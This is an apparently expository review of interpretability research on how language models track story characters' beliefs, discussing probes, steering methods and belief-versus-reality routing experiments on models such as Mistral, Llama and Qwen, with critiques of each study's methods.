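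Language models might be expected to keep track of other people's beliefs because doing so could help them predict text. Their training data come from many writers, each with their own beliefs and goals. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas (2022) argues that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of whoever probably produced the text, and that its representation of those properties can influence what it writes next. For example, a model will better predict a post by someone who thinks the moon landings were faked if it has picked up that opinion. Similarly, the next sentence of a story may depend on what a character believes, such as what Noor thinks is in her pitcher. But this argument is only about what would help with prediction, and simpler cues might often help just as much.

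### Noor and the oat milk

Zhu and colleagues took their stories from BigToM, a dataset that GPT-4 wrote by filling in 200 story templates. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it. While she is busy, a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other, which is a false-belief story because she still thinks the pitcher holds oat milk. A statement about the milk follows, with the oracle label and a second label for whether Noor, the protagonist, believes it.

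| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement after the story | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The milk pitcher contains almond milk. | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The milk pitcher contains oat milk. | No | No |
| No | The milk pitcher contains almond milk. | Yes | No |
| No | The milk pitcher contains oat milk. | No | Yes |

Noor believes half of the true statements and half of the false ones, so a probe that detects only whether a statement is true would score 50% at predicting what she believes.

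They ran the texts through Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. For every head, they recorded the activation at the last token and trained one linear probe to predict the oracle label and another to predict the protagonist's belief. Probes could predict the oracle label from many heads outside the earliest layers, and the best averaged 97.8% accuracy over 100 random splits of the data. For the protagonist's belief, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80%. That figure slightly overstates their accuracy, since the best head averaged 78.3% over the 100 splits.

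Zhu and colleagues tested their ten best heads against a baseline of 75%, not 50%, and all ten were significantly above it, though by a small margin. Suppose a head carried only two facts, whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. Noor believes the statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't. This is the same pattern as the match between Ada's words and her opinion of the weather, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right from the two facts, which is 75%. Because the ten heads exceed that limit, they probably carry some result of combining the two facts, or a cue that correlates with it.

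Another probe was used to sort each text into one of the four rows of the table. The best head's accuracy averaged 79.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. It was 84.0% on stories where Noor sees the swap and 75.3% on stories where she doesn't.

The oracle label is a much easier target. In the oat-milk story, almond milk is the last milk mentioned, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the statement matches the latest state in the text. That would not require the model to represent an all-knowing point of view.

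### Steering towards Noor's belief

Zhu and colleagues tested whether these directions affect what the model says. They gave it the stories with a question, such as whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk, and two possible answers. Without steering, Mistral answered correctly for 95% of the true-belief stories and 33% of the false-belief stories. It mostly chose whatever was true by the end of the story, regardless of what the character had seen.

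They then steered the model with a method called inference-time intervention, which shifts the output of selected heads before it enters the residual stream:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_\ell^h\left(\text{Att}_\ell^h(P_\ell^h x_\ell) + \alpha\,\sigma_\ell^h\,\theta_\ell^h\right).$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. $P$ maps the stream into a head's smaller space, $\text{Att}$ brings in information from other tokens, and $Q$ maps the result back. The added term shifts the head's output in the direction $\theta$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations in that direction. If $\theta$ has length 1, $\sigma$ is 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 10, the output moves by 3. The shift was applied to the 16 best heads.

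They tried four kinds of direction: random ones, the one that raises the protagonist probe's output, the one that lowers the oracle probe's output, and a joint direction from the four-way probe. The joint direction points towards the case in the bottom row of the table, where Noor believes a false statement. The last column below gives the share of scenarios in which the model answered both versions correctly.

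| Model and direction | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Protagonist only | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from the oracle | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Joint | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Protagonist only | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Away from the oracle | 65% | 46% | 44% |
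| Joint | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering along the random and protagonist-only directions had little effect, while steering along the joint direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories. But no statement in a true-belief story belongs in the bottom row of the table, so steering along the joint direction might just make the model choose whichever answer is no longer true. That would help with every false-belief story and hurt with every true-belief story, without making the model any better at working out what Noor knows.

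The last column helps to check this. Mistral gained 33 points on false-belief stories. Of these, 27 came from scenarios in which it now had both versions right, and the other 6 from scenarios in which it had only the false-belief version right. A shift of bias can't explain most of this gain. DeepSeek gained 27 points on false-belief stories, but 26 of them came from scenarios in which it had only the false-belief version right. Even the random directions gave a slightly higher score for getting both versions right. DeepSeek's average over the two conditions still rose from 60% to 68.5%, so there may be some real improvement as well.

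At least 2 of the 33 Mistral answers that steering corrected were also partly right without it, because they gave the right belief but the wrong option letter. In one story, a cat crushes the tomatoes that a chef called Juan has bought, and he doesn't notice. Without steering, Mistral chose the letter of the option that said Juan believed they were crushed, but then wrote that Juan believed they were ripe. It made the same kind of mistake in a story about a projector that loses power. With steering, it chose the right letter for Juan and gave no letter for the projector. A small part of the improvement therefore concerns the letters and not the beliefs.

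The directions carried over to other tasks, with smaller gains. Zhu and colleagues tested the joint direction from the belief questions on questions about what the character will do next, such as whether Noor will use the milk in the pitcher. Mistral's false-belief accuracy rose from 30% to 40%, and its score for both versions rose from 26% to 33%. In a harder task, the model had to infer a character's belief from an action, such as Noor going back to the fridge for oat milk. On this task, Mistral's false-belief accuracy rose from 22% to 38% and its score for both versions rose from 16% to 22%, but its true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 73%. DeepSeek's false-belief accuracy rose from 50% to 57%, but its score for both versions fell from 29% to 28%.

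The most useful test of transfer was on ToMi, a dataset in a different style. In one of its stories, Evelyn leaves the cellar and Owen moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. The reader has to infer from Evelyn's absence that she didn't see the move. Steering with the direction from BigToM raised Mistral's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71.0%, while random directions gave 63.3%. The same steering changed the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 57.5% to 57.7%, so it did not simply make the model better or worse at everything.

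### Size, fine-tuning and wording

Zhu and colleagues studied two models of the same size, both fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 12 models. Six were versions of Llama-2 with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, three of them fine-tuned for chat. The other six were Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, one of them fine-tuned. The study again used BigToM, but probed the residual stream instead of single attention heads.

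Probes decoded the oracle label easily in every model, with 95% accuracy even on the smallest Pythia. This fits the suspicion that a probe can get this label by matching a statement against the latest state in the text. The protagonist's belief became decodable only in the middle layers, and probe accuracy depended on model size, though not on size alone. Probes reached about 80% on Llama-2-13B and about 60% on Pythia-12B, which has a similar number of parameters, but Llama-2 trained on nearly seven times as much text.

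Fine-tuning improved probe results most in the smaller models. The best probe on the chat version of Llama-2 beat the best probe on the base version by 20 points at 7 billion parameters, 11.2 points at 13 billion and 5 points at 70 billion. It isn't clear why chat training should improve the representation of characters' beliefs. It may instead make the model respond more strongly to the statement at the end of the text, where the probe reads the model's activations.

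Bortoletto and colleagues ran two control tests. When they shuffled the labels, the probes fell to chance, even on the 70-billion-parameter models, where the probes have the most weights and could memorise most easily. They also reduced the activations to between 2 and 1,000 principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and found that relatively few were enough to recover most of the accuracy. They conclude that the probes detect structured representations of belief and not spurious correlations. The controls do rule out that the probes memorised the labels. But shuffling destroys every link between text and label, including the link between "does not see" and a false belief, so a probe that relied on this phrase would also fall to chance.

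In the early layers, probes for the protagonist's belief did worse than guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and report that Zhu and colleagues had the same problem and set all scores below 50% to 50%. But a probe that had only memorised noise should score around 50%. Versions of the same story may have ended up in both the training and the test data, which could explain the lower scores. Suppose a linear probe has learned three rows of the oat-milk table using a weighted sum of whether the statement is true and whether Noor saw the swap. The same sum gives the wrong answer for the fourth row. If this is what happened, the early layers represent both facts but have not yet combined them into Noor's belief.

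Accuracy also depended on the wording of the text. Stating the character's initial belief outright ("Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk") raised accuracy. Putting ten random tokens before the final statement lowered it. Adding "In the end" to the statement also lowered it, even though the phrase should only have made the statement clearer. Adding a statement from an unrelated story, such as "The water valve is closed", lowered accuracy for the protagonist's belief in every model, but oracle accuracy stayed around 95%.

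Bortoletto and colleagues call the representations of other people's beliefs brittle for this reason. If the model worked out what Noor believes and stored the result reliably, such small changes shouldn't matter much. The random tokens and "In the end" are better evidence of brittleness than the water valve, because they leave the statement about Noor at the end of the text. The probe reads the last token, which in the valve example belongs to the sentence about the valve, so the representation of Noor's belief may still be intact at an earlier token.

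### Steering without a probe

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered without training any probes. Their method, contrastive activation addition, takes a story $p$ with a correct completion $c^+$ and an incorrect completion $c^-$, and averages the difference in activations over a set $D$ of such examples:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\left[a_\ell(p,c^+) - a_\ell(p,c^-)\right].$$

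The steering vector is a difference of means, and the method adds a multiple of it to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. For Llama-2-70B, the method needs 80 vectors, one per layer, while inference-time intervention needs a probe for each of 5,120 attention heads.

The clearest success was with Llama-2-13B-chat. With the same steering strength and layer for all three scores, its accuracy rose from 84% to 97% on true-belief stories, from 56% to 94% on false-belief stories and from 47% to 91% on both together. Inference-time intervention raised accuracy on both together to only 59%. The added vector was the same for every story, so it could not have given the model information about which milk Noor had in mind. It must have made the model rely more on information it had already computed from the story.

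The results for small models are less convincing. Before steering, Llama-2-7B and three of the Pythia models scored exactly 44% on true-belief stories, on false-belief stories and on both together, in all three tasks. They probably always chose the same letter, and the correct answer probably had the same letter in both versions of a story. Always choosing the other letter would then give up to 56%. Llama-2-7B scored 54% on both versions after steering, so steering may only have changed which letter the model usually chose.

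For most of the models, the steering strength and layer differ from score to score. For instance, Llama-2-70B's scores of 97% on false belief and 99% on true belief come from different steering settings. Choosing the settings separately for each score tends to overstate how well the method works.

Bortoletto and colleagues also report a control in which the event in the story doesn't change anything, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the drink. Steering seems to help with these stories too. But for all 12 models, with and without steering, the scores are identical to those for ordinary true-belief stories, and so are the steering strengths and layers. The control results may be a copy of the true-belief results, in which case they aren't extra evidence.

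Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, applied the same method to Gemma-3-4B to find out what steering changes inside the model. On 1,000 false-belief stories from BigToM, steering raised accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%. Each question had two options, so the steered model still scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Steering corrected 217 answers, so it must also have made 75 correct answers wrong. Every test story involved a false belief, so a mere shift towards the character's outdated belief could account for the whole gain.

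To see what steering changed, Chulo and Joshi trained probes for 45 "cognitive actions", such as perceiving emotions, questioning an assumption or generating hypotheses. They trained the probes on 31,500 short first-person texts that Gemma had written on request. For each story, they counted the middle layers in which a probe detected the action, with and without steering. With steering, the count rose by an average of 1.73 layers for emotion perception and fell by 1.24 for questioning. They conclude that emotional understanding, not analytical reasoning, mediates the model's success.

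That conclusion doesn't follow from the data. Adding a fixed vector $v$ to an activation changes the score of any linear probe with weights $w$ by $w \cdot v$, whatever the model is doing. If the steering vector points partly in the same direction as the emotion probe, the probe's score will rise even if emotion plays no role in the answer. Later layers can respond to the added vector in more complicated ways, but Chulo and Joshi report no comparison with random vectors of the same size, or between the stories where steering helped and those where it didn't. To show mediation, they would have to steer the model as before, remove the rise along the emotion direction and find that the improvement disappears.

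The idea is also odd given that the stories are mostly about things like milk and coral. Hypothesis generation rose by 1.63 layers, nearly as much as emotion perception, so the same results would also support the claim that steering makes the model consider more explanations. They show only that the steered activations look more like some of Gemma's first-person texts and less like others.

### Shortcuts in the stories

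A simple rule is enough to answer every belief question in the oat-milk design. The answer is the earlier state if the text says that the character didn't notice the change, and the later state otherwise. A model could apply this rule by combining a word like "not" with the order of two events. Since the model would have combined these two facts, a probe could decode the character's belief with over 75% accuracy. Steering could also change the answer. The results would look much the same whether the model had worked out what Noor believes or had learned this rule.

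Inferring a belief from what a person saw is arguably part of understanding beliefs, but the rule fails when the person learns the truth another way. Suppose Noor doesn't see the swap but tastes the milk, or the coworker tells her about it. She now knows that the pitcher contains almond milk, but the text still contains the words "does not see". A probe that had learned to detect her belief should change its output, while a probe that had learned the rule would not.

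Tomer Ullman (2023) tried alterations of this kind on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. In the standard story, Sam finds a bag that is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate", and she can't see inside. The model correctly said she would believe it contained chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent, and in another version made Sam unable to read. The model still tended to answer "chocolate", apparently because it had learned the plot about a misleading label. Newer models may well handle these particular stories, partly because they have been public for years. The results are useful mainly as an example of how probing experiments could alter their stories. Zhu and colleagues' transfer to ToMi comes closest to doing this, because ToMi shows that a character missed something by having her leave the room. But its stories still follow the standard plot, in which the right answer for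 anyone who was absent is the object's earlier place.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, controlled for some of the simpler shortcuts. They did not use probes, but tested the predictions of 41 models whose weights are public. They used 12 scenarios in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, with the first character either present or absent. Each scenario had 16 versions. Every version mentions both places twice, and the order of first and last mention varies, so a model can't succeed by always choosing the place it read about most often or most recently. Each passage breaks off before the last word, as in "John thinks the book is in the", and the measure is how much more probable the model finds the original place than the new one:

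$$\log P(\text{original place}) - \log P(\text{new place}).$$

This difference depended significantly on what the character knew in 14 of the 41 models, always in the right direction. The best models got 74.5% of the passages right, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who read the same material, and the average model got 56.4% right. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 points higher. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, and most of the models they tested were small, so the figures are weak evidence of what the best current systems can do. They are relevant to the probing results, which come from models of similar size. If many such models are barely sensitive to what a character knows once the order of mention varies, a high probe score on BigToM may be partly due to its more uniform stories.

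They also found that the word "thinks" can influence the result. Both people and models were more likely to choose the original place after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", even when John had seen the object move and the original place was wrong. People often say that somebody "thinks" something when it is doubtful or false, and a model can learn this from its training text without keeping track of anyone in the story. The size of this effect in people was in the middle of the models' range, but what the character knew had a larger effect on people than on any of the models. So the word "thinks" alone can make a model seem better at false-belief stories than it is. It can't explain why steering improved the score for both versions of the BigToM stories, because the question has the same wording in both.

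The results support the first premise for simple stories. Mid-sized models carry information about a character's belief that differs from the oracle label, and changing their activations along related directions can change their answers. The evidence is weaker on whether this information is about belief or only about negation and the order of events. Tracing how a model computes its answer is one way to find out.

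The second premise, that a model separates what someone believes from what they say, has hardly been tested. Noor never says anything about the milk, and her belief depends only on what she sees. A test could have her say "Here's your oat milk cappuccino" as she hands over the drink. If she missed the swap, this is an honest mistake, and if she saw it, it is probably a lie. Her words and the milk are the same in both cases, so a model has to use what she believes to tell the cases apart. The test would also need versions in which she says the milk is almond, for the same reason that a dataset can't have Ada always say "Lovely weather".

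## How a model keeps a belief apart from reality

To find out whether a model works out a character's belief or takes a shortcut, researchers can trace information through the model from the names in a story to the word in the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using stories about two people and two drinks. They found that the model does use the order of events, but to organize the information in the story rather than as a shortcut to the answer.

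### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

Prakash and colleagues wrote a dataset, CausalToM, because they needed stories that would stay coherent when they changed one detail. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt includes a question about what one of them believes a container holds, and ends with "Answer:". Under the prompt's instructions, characters have beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and the right answer is "unknown" if a character has no belief about the container.

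According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" in five steps:

1. It gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID, a component of the activation that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. Bob would get the same ID if his name were David.
2. Attention heads copy the IDs of the character and the container to the drink that belongs with them. The vector at "coffee" now contains "second character, second container" as well as its own ID, "second drink".
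3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention carries their IDs to the last token, which is the colon after "Answer".
4. "Second character, second container" at the last token matches the copy at "coffee". An attention head therefore attends to "coffee" and brings back its ID, "second drink".
5. "Second drink" at the last token matches the ID at "coffee", and a head brings back the word itself.

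Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 lookbacks. In a lookback, the model has put copies of the same information at two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is the address, and next to it is the payload, the information the model may use later. The copy at the later token is the pointer. When pointer and address match, attention moves the payload to the later token. Step 4 is the binding lookback, whose payload is the ID "second drink". In step 5, the answer lookback, that ID serves as the pointer and the payload is the word "coffee".

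The matching uses the queries and keys of ordinary attention. In a toy version, "first" is $(1,0)$, "second" is $(0,1)$, and the character's ID comes before the container's. The address at "beer" is then $(1,0,1,0)$ and the address at "coffee" is $(0,1,0,1)$. The pointer for Carla and the cup is also $(0,1,0,1)$. Its dot product is 0 with the address at "beer" and 2 with the address at "coffee", so a softmax over the two gives "coffee" 88% of the weight.

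If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the pointer is $(1,0,0,1)$. It has a dot product of 1 with both addresses, so neither drink is a better match, and the right answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues' pseudocode has no step for this case, so it isn't clear how a failed match leads to the word "unknown". But in their experiments, swapping the characters' ordering IDs changed "unknown" to the name of a drink, which suggests that the mismatch causes the "unknown" answer.

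Prakash and colleagues suggest that this indirect method suits a model that reads the story before the question. The model can't work out every possible answer in advance, but it can store information with an address and retrieve it if needed.

### Swapping the IDs

They tested the proposal mainly on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Each experiment used interchange interventions on 80 pairs of stories. Without intervention, the model answered the questions about all of these stories correctly.

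The answer lookback can be tested with a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The question is again about Carla and the cup, so the right answer is "coffee" in the original story and "tea" in the second. The test is to copy the activation at the last token of the tea story to the same place in the coffee story. If the activation contains the word "tea", the model should answer "tea". If it contains only the ID "first drink", as the answer lookback predicts, the model should look up the first drink in the coffee story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

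Llama answered "tea" in all 80 cases when the swap came after layer 56, and "beer" when it came at layers 34 to 52. The "beer" answers are the best evidence for ordering IDs, because a model that only associated Carla or the cup with a particular drink would not be expected to give them.

| What the swap changes | Where the activations are | Layers at which it works | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
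| Ordering IDs of characters and containers | Their names in the story | 20–34 | "coffee" to "beer" |
| Address and payload of the binding lookback | The two drinks | 33–38 | "coffee" to "beer" |
| Pointer of the answer lookback | The last token | 34–52 | "coffee" to "beer" |
| Payload of the answer lookback | The last token | after 56 | "coffee" to "tea" |
| Visibility ID | The sentence about who can observe whom | 10–23 | "unknown" to a drink |
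| Payload of the visibility lookback | The question and "Answer:" | after 31 | "unknown" to a drink |

The swap in the top row works only if the researchers also hold the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the model computes new addresses from the changed IDs, so the pointer and address change together and still match. The answer then mostly stays the same, as the proposal also predicts.

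For the second row, Prakash and colleagues used two stories that differed only in which sentence came first. They replaced each drink's activation with that of the same drink in the other story, which changed the drink's place in the order but not the word. This made the model answer "beer" when asked about Carla's cup.

### Who can see whom

In the story so far, neither character sees what the other does. Other versions of the story add "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob should know about the coffee in these versions, but the pointer for Bob and the cup still matches neither drink.

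Prakash and colleagues propose that a third lookback solves this problem. The model creates a visibility ID at the sentence about who can observe whom. One copy stays there as the address, and another goes to the question as the pointer. When they match, the model retrieves a payload at the question that lets it use what Carla knows to answer the question about Bob.

To test this, they swapped in activations from a story where Bob can observe Carla. Swapping the visibility sentence alone changed the model's answer from "unknown" to "coffee" up to layer 23, and swapping the question and "Answer:" alone did so after layer 31. Neither swap worked alone between those layers, but swapping both together worked from layer 10 onwards. This is expected if a pointer and an address have to match between layers 23 and 31, because swapping only one creates a mismatch.

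The payload's contents are less certain. When Prakash and colleagues stopped the visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, the interventions became less successful. They speculate that the payload is the ordering ID of the observed character, here Carla.

The same pattern of layers appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, shifted to fit each model's size. These were among the few models that could do the task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, got 35% of the questions right without visibility sentences and 8.5% with them. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, even the models Prakash and colleagues selected couldn't reliably answer the questions about visibility.

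### Is this about belief?

Carla correctly believes that the cup contains coffee. The five steps would work just as well for the question "What did Carla put in the cup?" They describe how the model finds the drink that goes with a person and a container, which many tasks unrelated to beliefs also require.

The visibility lookback is closer to belief, because it depends on what a character can observe. But a character who observes nothing has no belief about the container, so CausalToM never contains a belief that conflicts with reality. The prompt also states the rule for who knows what, so the model may be following a rule it would not apply without being told.

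There is some evidence from stories where a character's belief is actually false. Prakash and colleagues ran a few of the experiments on BigToM, the dataset with Noor's oat milk, and found the pointer and payload of the answer lookback in nearly the same layers as in the other dataset. When they swapped activations between stories where the character does and doesn't notice the change, Llama's answer also switched to the other state. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM stories are hard to alter cleanly. The subspaces that carried the pointer also differed considerably between the two datasets.

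### Blue for Anna, red in reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied direct conflicts between a belief and a fact. A typical text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then has to complete "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The belief and the fact come in random order, so a model can't reliably succeed by repeating the last colour. The models were versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters. Models without instruction training tended to repeat the last colour, so they also got a few worked examples in different wording.

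The experiments used distributed alignment search, a method for finding the small part of an activation that controls an answer. It uses interchange interventions between texts with different answers, and an optimiser adjusts which part of the activation is swapped until the answer changes as reliably as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The part doesn't have to be a set of individual numbers in the vector. It is a subspace, which means a few directions in which the activation can vary. If the columns of $R$ are these directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new activation is

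$$\tilde{h} = h + RR^{\top}(h' - h),$$

where $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ is the donor, the activation from the other text. For example, let $h = (2,1)$ and $h' = (5,3)$, and let the subspace be the single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The difference between the activations is $(3,2)$, and its component along the direction is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.4$. The swap adds $3.4 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ and gives $(4.04, 3.72)$. This matches the donor along the chosen direction and the original at right angles to it.

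Steele and colleagues first applied the method at the colour words. They trained a subspace to change the answer about Anna's belief and then tested it on the question about reality, and did the same in the other direction. They measured how much of the effect carried over, on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the trained subspace's effect on its own question. The result was 0.95 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 for Mistral-7B and 0.87 for OLMo-2-7B. The same subspace, which they call the value slot, therefore holds the colour whether the model is answering about Anna's belief or about reality. It worked about as well for materials as for colours.

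The value slot also holds beliefs that the model has to infer. In some texts, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it, so the model must infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. A subspace trained on stated beliefs could control most of these inferred beliefs, and vice versa, at least in models without instruction training. Steele and colleagues see this as evidence that stated and inferred beliefs share a representation. But the slot also holds the true colour, so the overlap is weak evidence about how models represent belief in particular.

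Their tests of what determines the inferred beliefs are more informative. When they changed which painter Carol saw, the models' answers changed in about 99% of cases. When they followed a stated belief with a sentence about who saw what, the answers stayed the same in at least 95% of cases. A model that reacted to the words "see" and "not" wherever they occurred would probably have changed its answer in both tests.

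### The router

Since the value slot is the same for belief and reality, the model must select between them elsewhere. Steele and colleagues found that it does so at the last token of the question. They used a separate text, the anchor, that states a belief about a different object and colour, such as "Ben believes the bowl is green". They then swapped a small part of the anchor's activation into the last token of "The cup is", which the models usually complete with the true colour, red.

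The models now answered "blue", which is what Anna believes about the cup. The swap made them answer from the belief frame but did not carry a colour over, since that would have made them answer "green", which they never did. Conversely, an anchor about reality made the models answer a question about Anna's belief with "red". Both swaps worked in 100% of cases in all three model families. Steele and colleagues call these subspaces routers.

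Belief and reality have separate routers. Using one in place of the other recovered at most 0.28 of the effect, which is below the limit of 0.30 that Steele and colleagues set for treating the routers as separate. They set that limit in advance only for the runs on Mistral and OLMo-2, where the highest figure was 0.01, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact limit.

To check whether the models normally use the routers, Steele and colleagues also removed them from ordinary runs without any donor.

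| Model | Router removed | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Belief | 95.6% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 100% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 77% | 2% |

After the removal, the models tended to answer from the other frame. Removing the wrong router or a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference. This is better evidence that the models use the component than the steering experiments on Noor, because it only removes a small part of the model and adds nothing new.

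### What a perfect probe misses

Steele and colleagues also trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations at the colour words. The probe classified each colour as coming from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. Its accuracy was 100% in every layer from 1 to 28, while probes with shuffled labels were close to chance.

The value slot at the colour word controls the answer and works the same way for belief and reality, so this result alone doesn't show that the model separates the two there. The probe may also get its perfect score in layer 1 by detecting little more than copies of the words "believes" and "In reality". They are only a few tokens away, so a single layer of attention may be enough to copy them to the colour word.

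The information at the colour word may still be useful. When the router selects the belief frame, the model still has to find the colour that belongs to Anna, so something must mark "blue" as hers. The probe may be reading this mark. In Prakash and colleagues' terms, the mark would be an address and the router would be a pointer. Steele and colleagues think the router may be close to a pointer, but note that confirming this would require intervening on the attention queries and keys. They report no experiment that removes the mark from the colour word while leaving the colour intact.

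The probes on Noor's beliefs read the activation at the end of a statement about the milk, so they could succeed by detecting the result of comparing the statement with her belief. A high score therefore doesn't show where the model stores that belief, or what determines whether it uses her belief or the truth.

### Could the method have found anything?

A subspace that an optimiser chose because it changes the answer may not be the one the model relies on. Researchers face the same problem when they test whether a model follows an algorithm, because they need a map from the model's activations to the algorithm's steps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can be any reversible function, however complicated, then under a few fairly mild conditions every algorithm fits every network that solves the task.

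They also tried it on language models, with a task that involves working out who receives something. In one sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and Kristi gives it to someone, who must be Juana. A flexible map made the interventions agree perfectly with an algorithm for this task, even in untrained models with random weights that couldn't do it.

Steele and colleagues reply that they allow only linear subspaces, compare every effect with random subspaces, and rely on results that fitting alone would not produce. They did not optimise the belief subspace to work for reality or to keep the two routers apart. The removal experiment also uses no donor.

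This answers the theorem, which Sutter and colleagues say doesn't apply in the same form to linear maps. It is a weaker answer to their finding that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and so may have learned part of the task. They also found that a map trained on one set of names failed on new names, and they recommend testing whether a map generalises. Steele and colleagues test on new combinations, but draw the colours, names and objects from small sets. In their best test of generalisation, which they ran on one model, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced". A stricter test would train a subspace on some colours and try it on others.

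This objection applies less to the main experiments of Prakash and colleagues. They moved whole activations from one story to another, which requires no map that could overfit. Only their additional results on small subspaces depend on fitting.

The router results have other limits. All the texts follow a few short templates, and the models have at most 14 billion parameters. One control also failed. Inserting the belief router into a question already about belief should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it sometimes spoiled the answer. In Mistral the control was uninformative, because a random subspace preserved the answer about as often as the router did (63.3% compared with 66.7%). Steele and colleagues attribute the failure to anchor texts whose activations differ slightly from those the model normally has at that point. That explanation is plausible, but it means the swap does more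 than choose a frame.

### Other frames, and what Anna says

In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied hypothetical, fictional and past situations as well as beliefs, using texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They trained a subspace to control the model's answer for one kind of situation, then tested it on the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the trained subspace's effect on its own kind of situation, the average effect on the other kinds was 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. All three models passed the 0.7 threshold that the researchers had set in advance for a shared mechanism, though Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B only just did.

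If this is right, a model handles "Anna believes" partly the way it handles "in the painting", and has no mechanism specific to minds. But the evidence comes from models with about 3 billion parameters. In the paper on belief, Steele and colleagues found that a Qwen model of this size couldn't reliably keep a belief apart from a conflicting fact. The shared subspace in small models and the routers in larger ones may be different mechanisms.

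The second premise, that a model separates what someone believes from what they say, requires the model to treat "Anna says" as a separate frame. Steele and colleagues come close to testing this in their companion paper. Reported speech is one of their nine kinds of frame, and a probe could recover the reported colour about as well as a believed or painted one. In a separate question-answering test, a capable model almost always kept the colour somebody "once said" apart from the contrasting colour in the text. But they report no intervention on reported speech, and they leave it out of their experiments on transfer between frames.

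Language models group reported speech with belief, as two kinds of attitude report. Probes that distinguish a frame from reality transferred much better between frames in the same group (0.89 to 0.92) than between frames in different groups (0.53 to 0.76). A probe trained to detect what Anna believes might therefore also respond to what she says. This would rarely show in ordinary text, because people mostly say what they believe, but it would make the probe useless for detecting lies.

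Similar frames can have separate routers. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", Steele and colleagues found one router for Alice's past belief and another for her present one in instruction-trained Qwen and OLMo-2 models. There was no transfer between the two routers, although both use the same value slot. Beliefs about beliefs, which a hearer needs to tell irony from a lie, may also have separate routers. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the router for what Anna thinks Ben thinks was different from the one for what Ben thinks. Steele and colleagues treat this result as preliminary, and so far it comes from only one model.

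Models did worse with uncertain beliefs. Given "X might believe the cup is blue" alongside "X believes it is red", they often answered "red" to both questions. This could be a problem when interpreting real conversation, where a hearer often has to guess what the speaker believes.

A direct test of whether speech has its own frame would need three colours, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna says the cup is green. In reality the cup is red." Researchers could train one router for what Anna believes and another for what she says. If each router worked only for its own question, the model would have a separate frame for her words. If either worked for both questions, the model might have only a general frame for Anna's version of events. The test would also need texts with blue and green swapped, so that the routers couldn't rely on particular colours.

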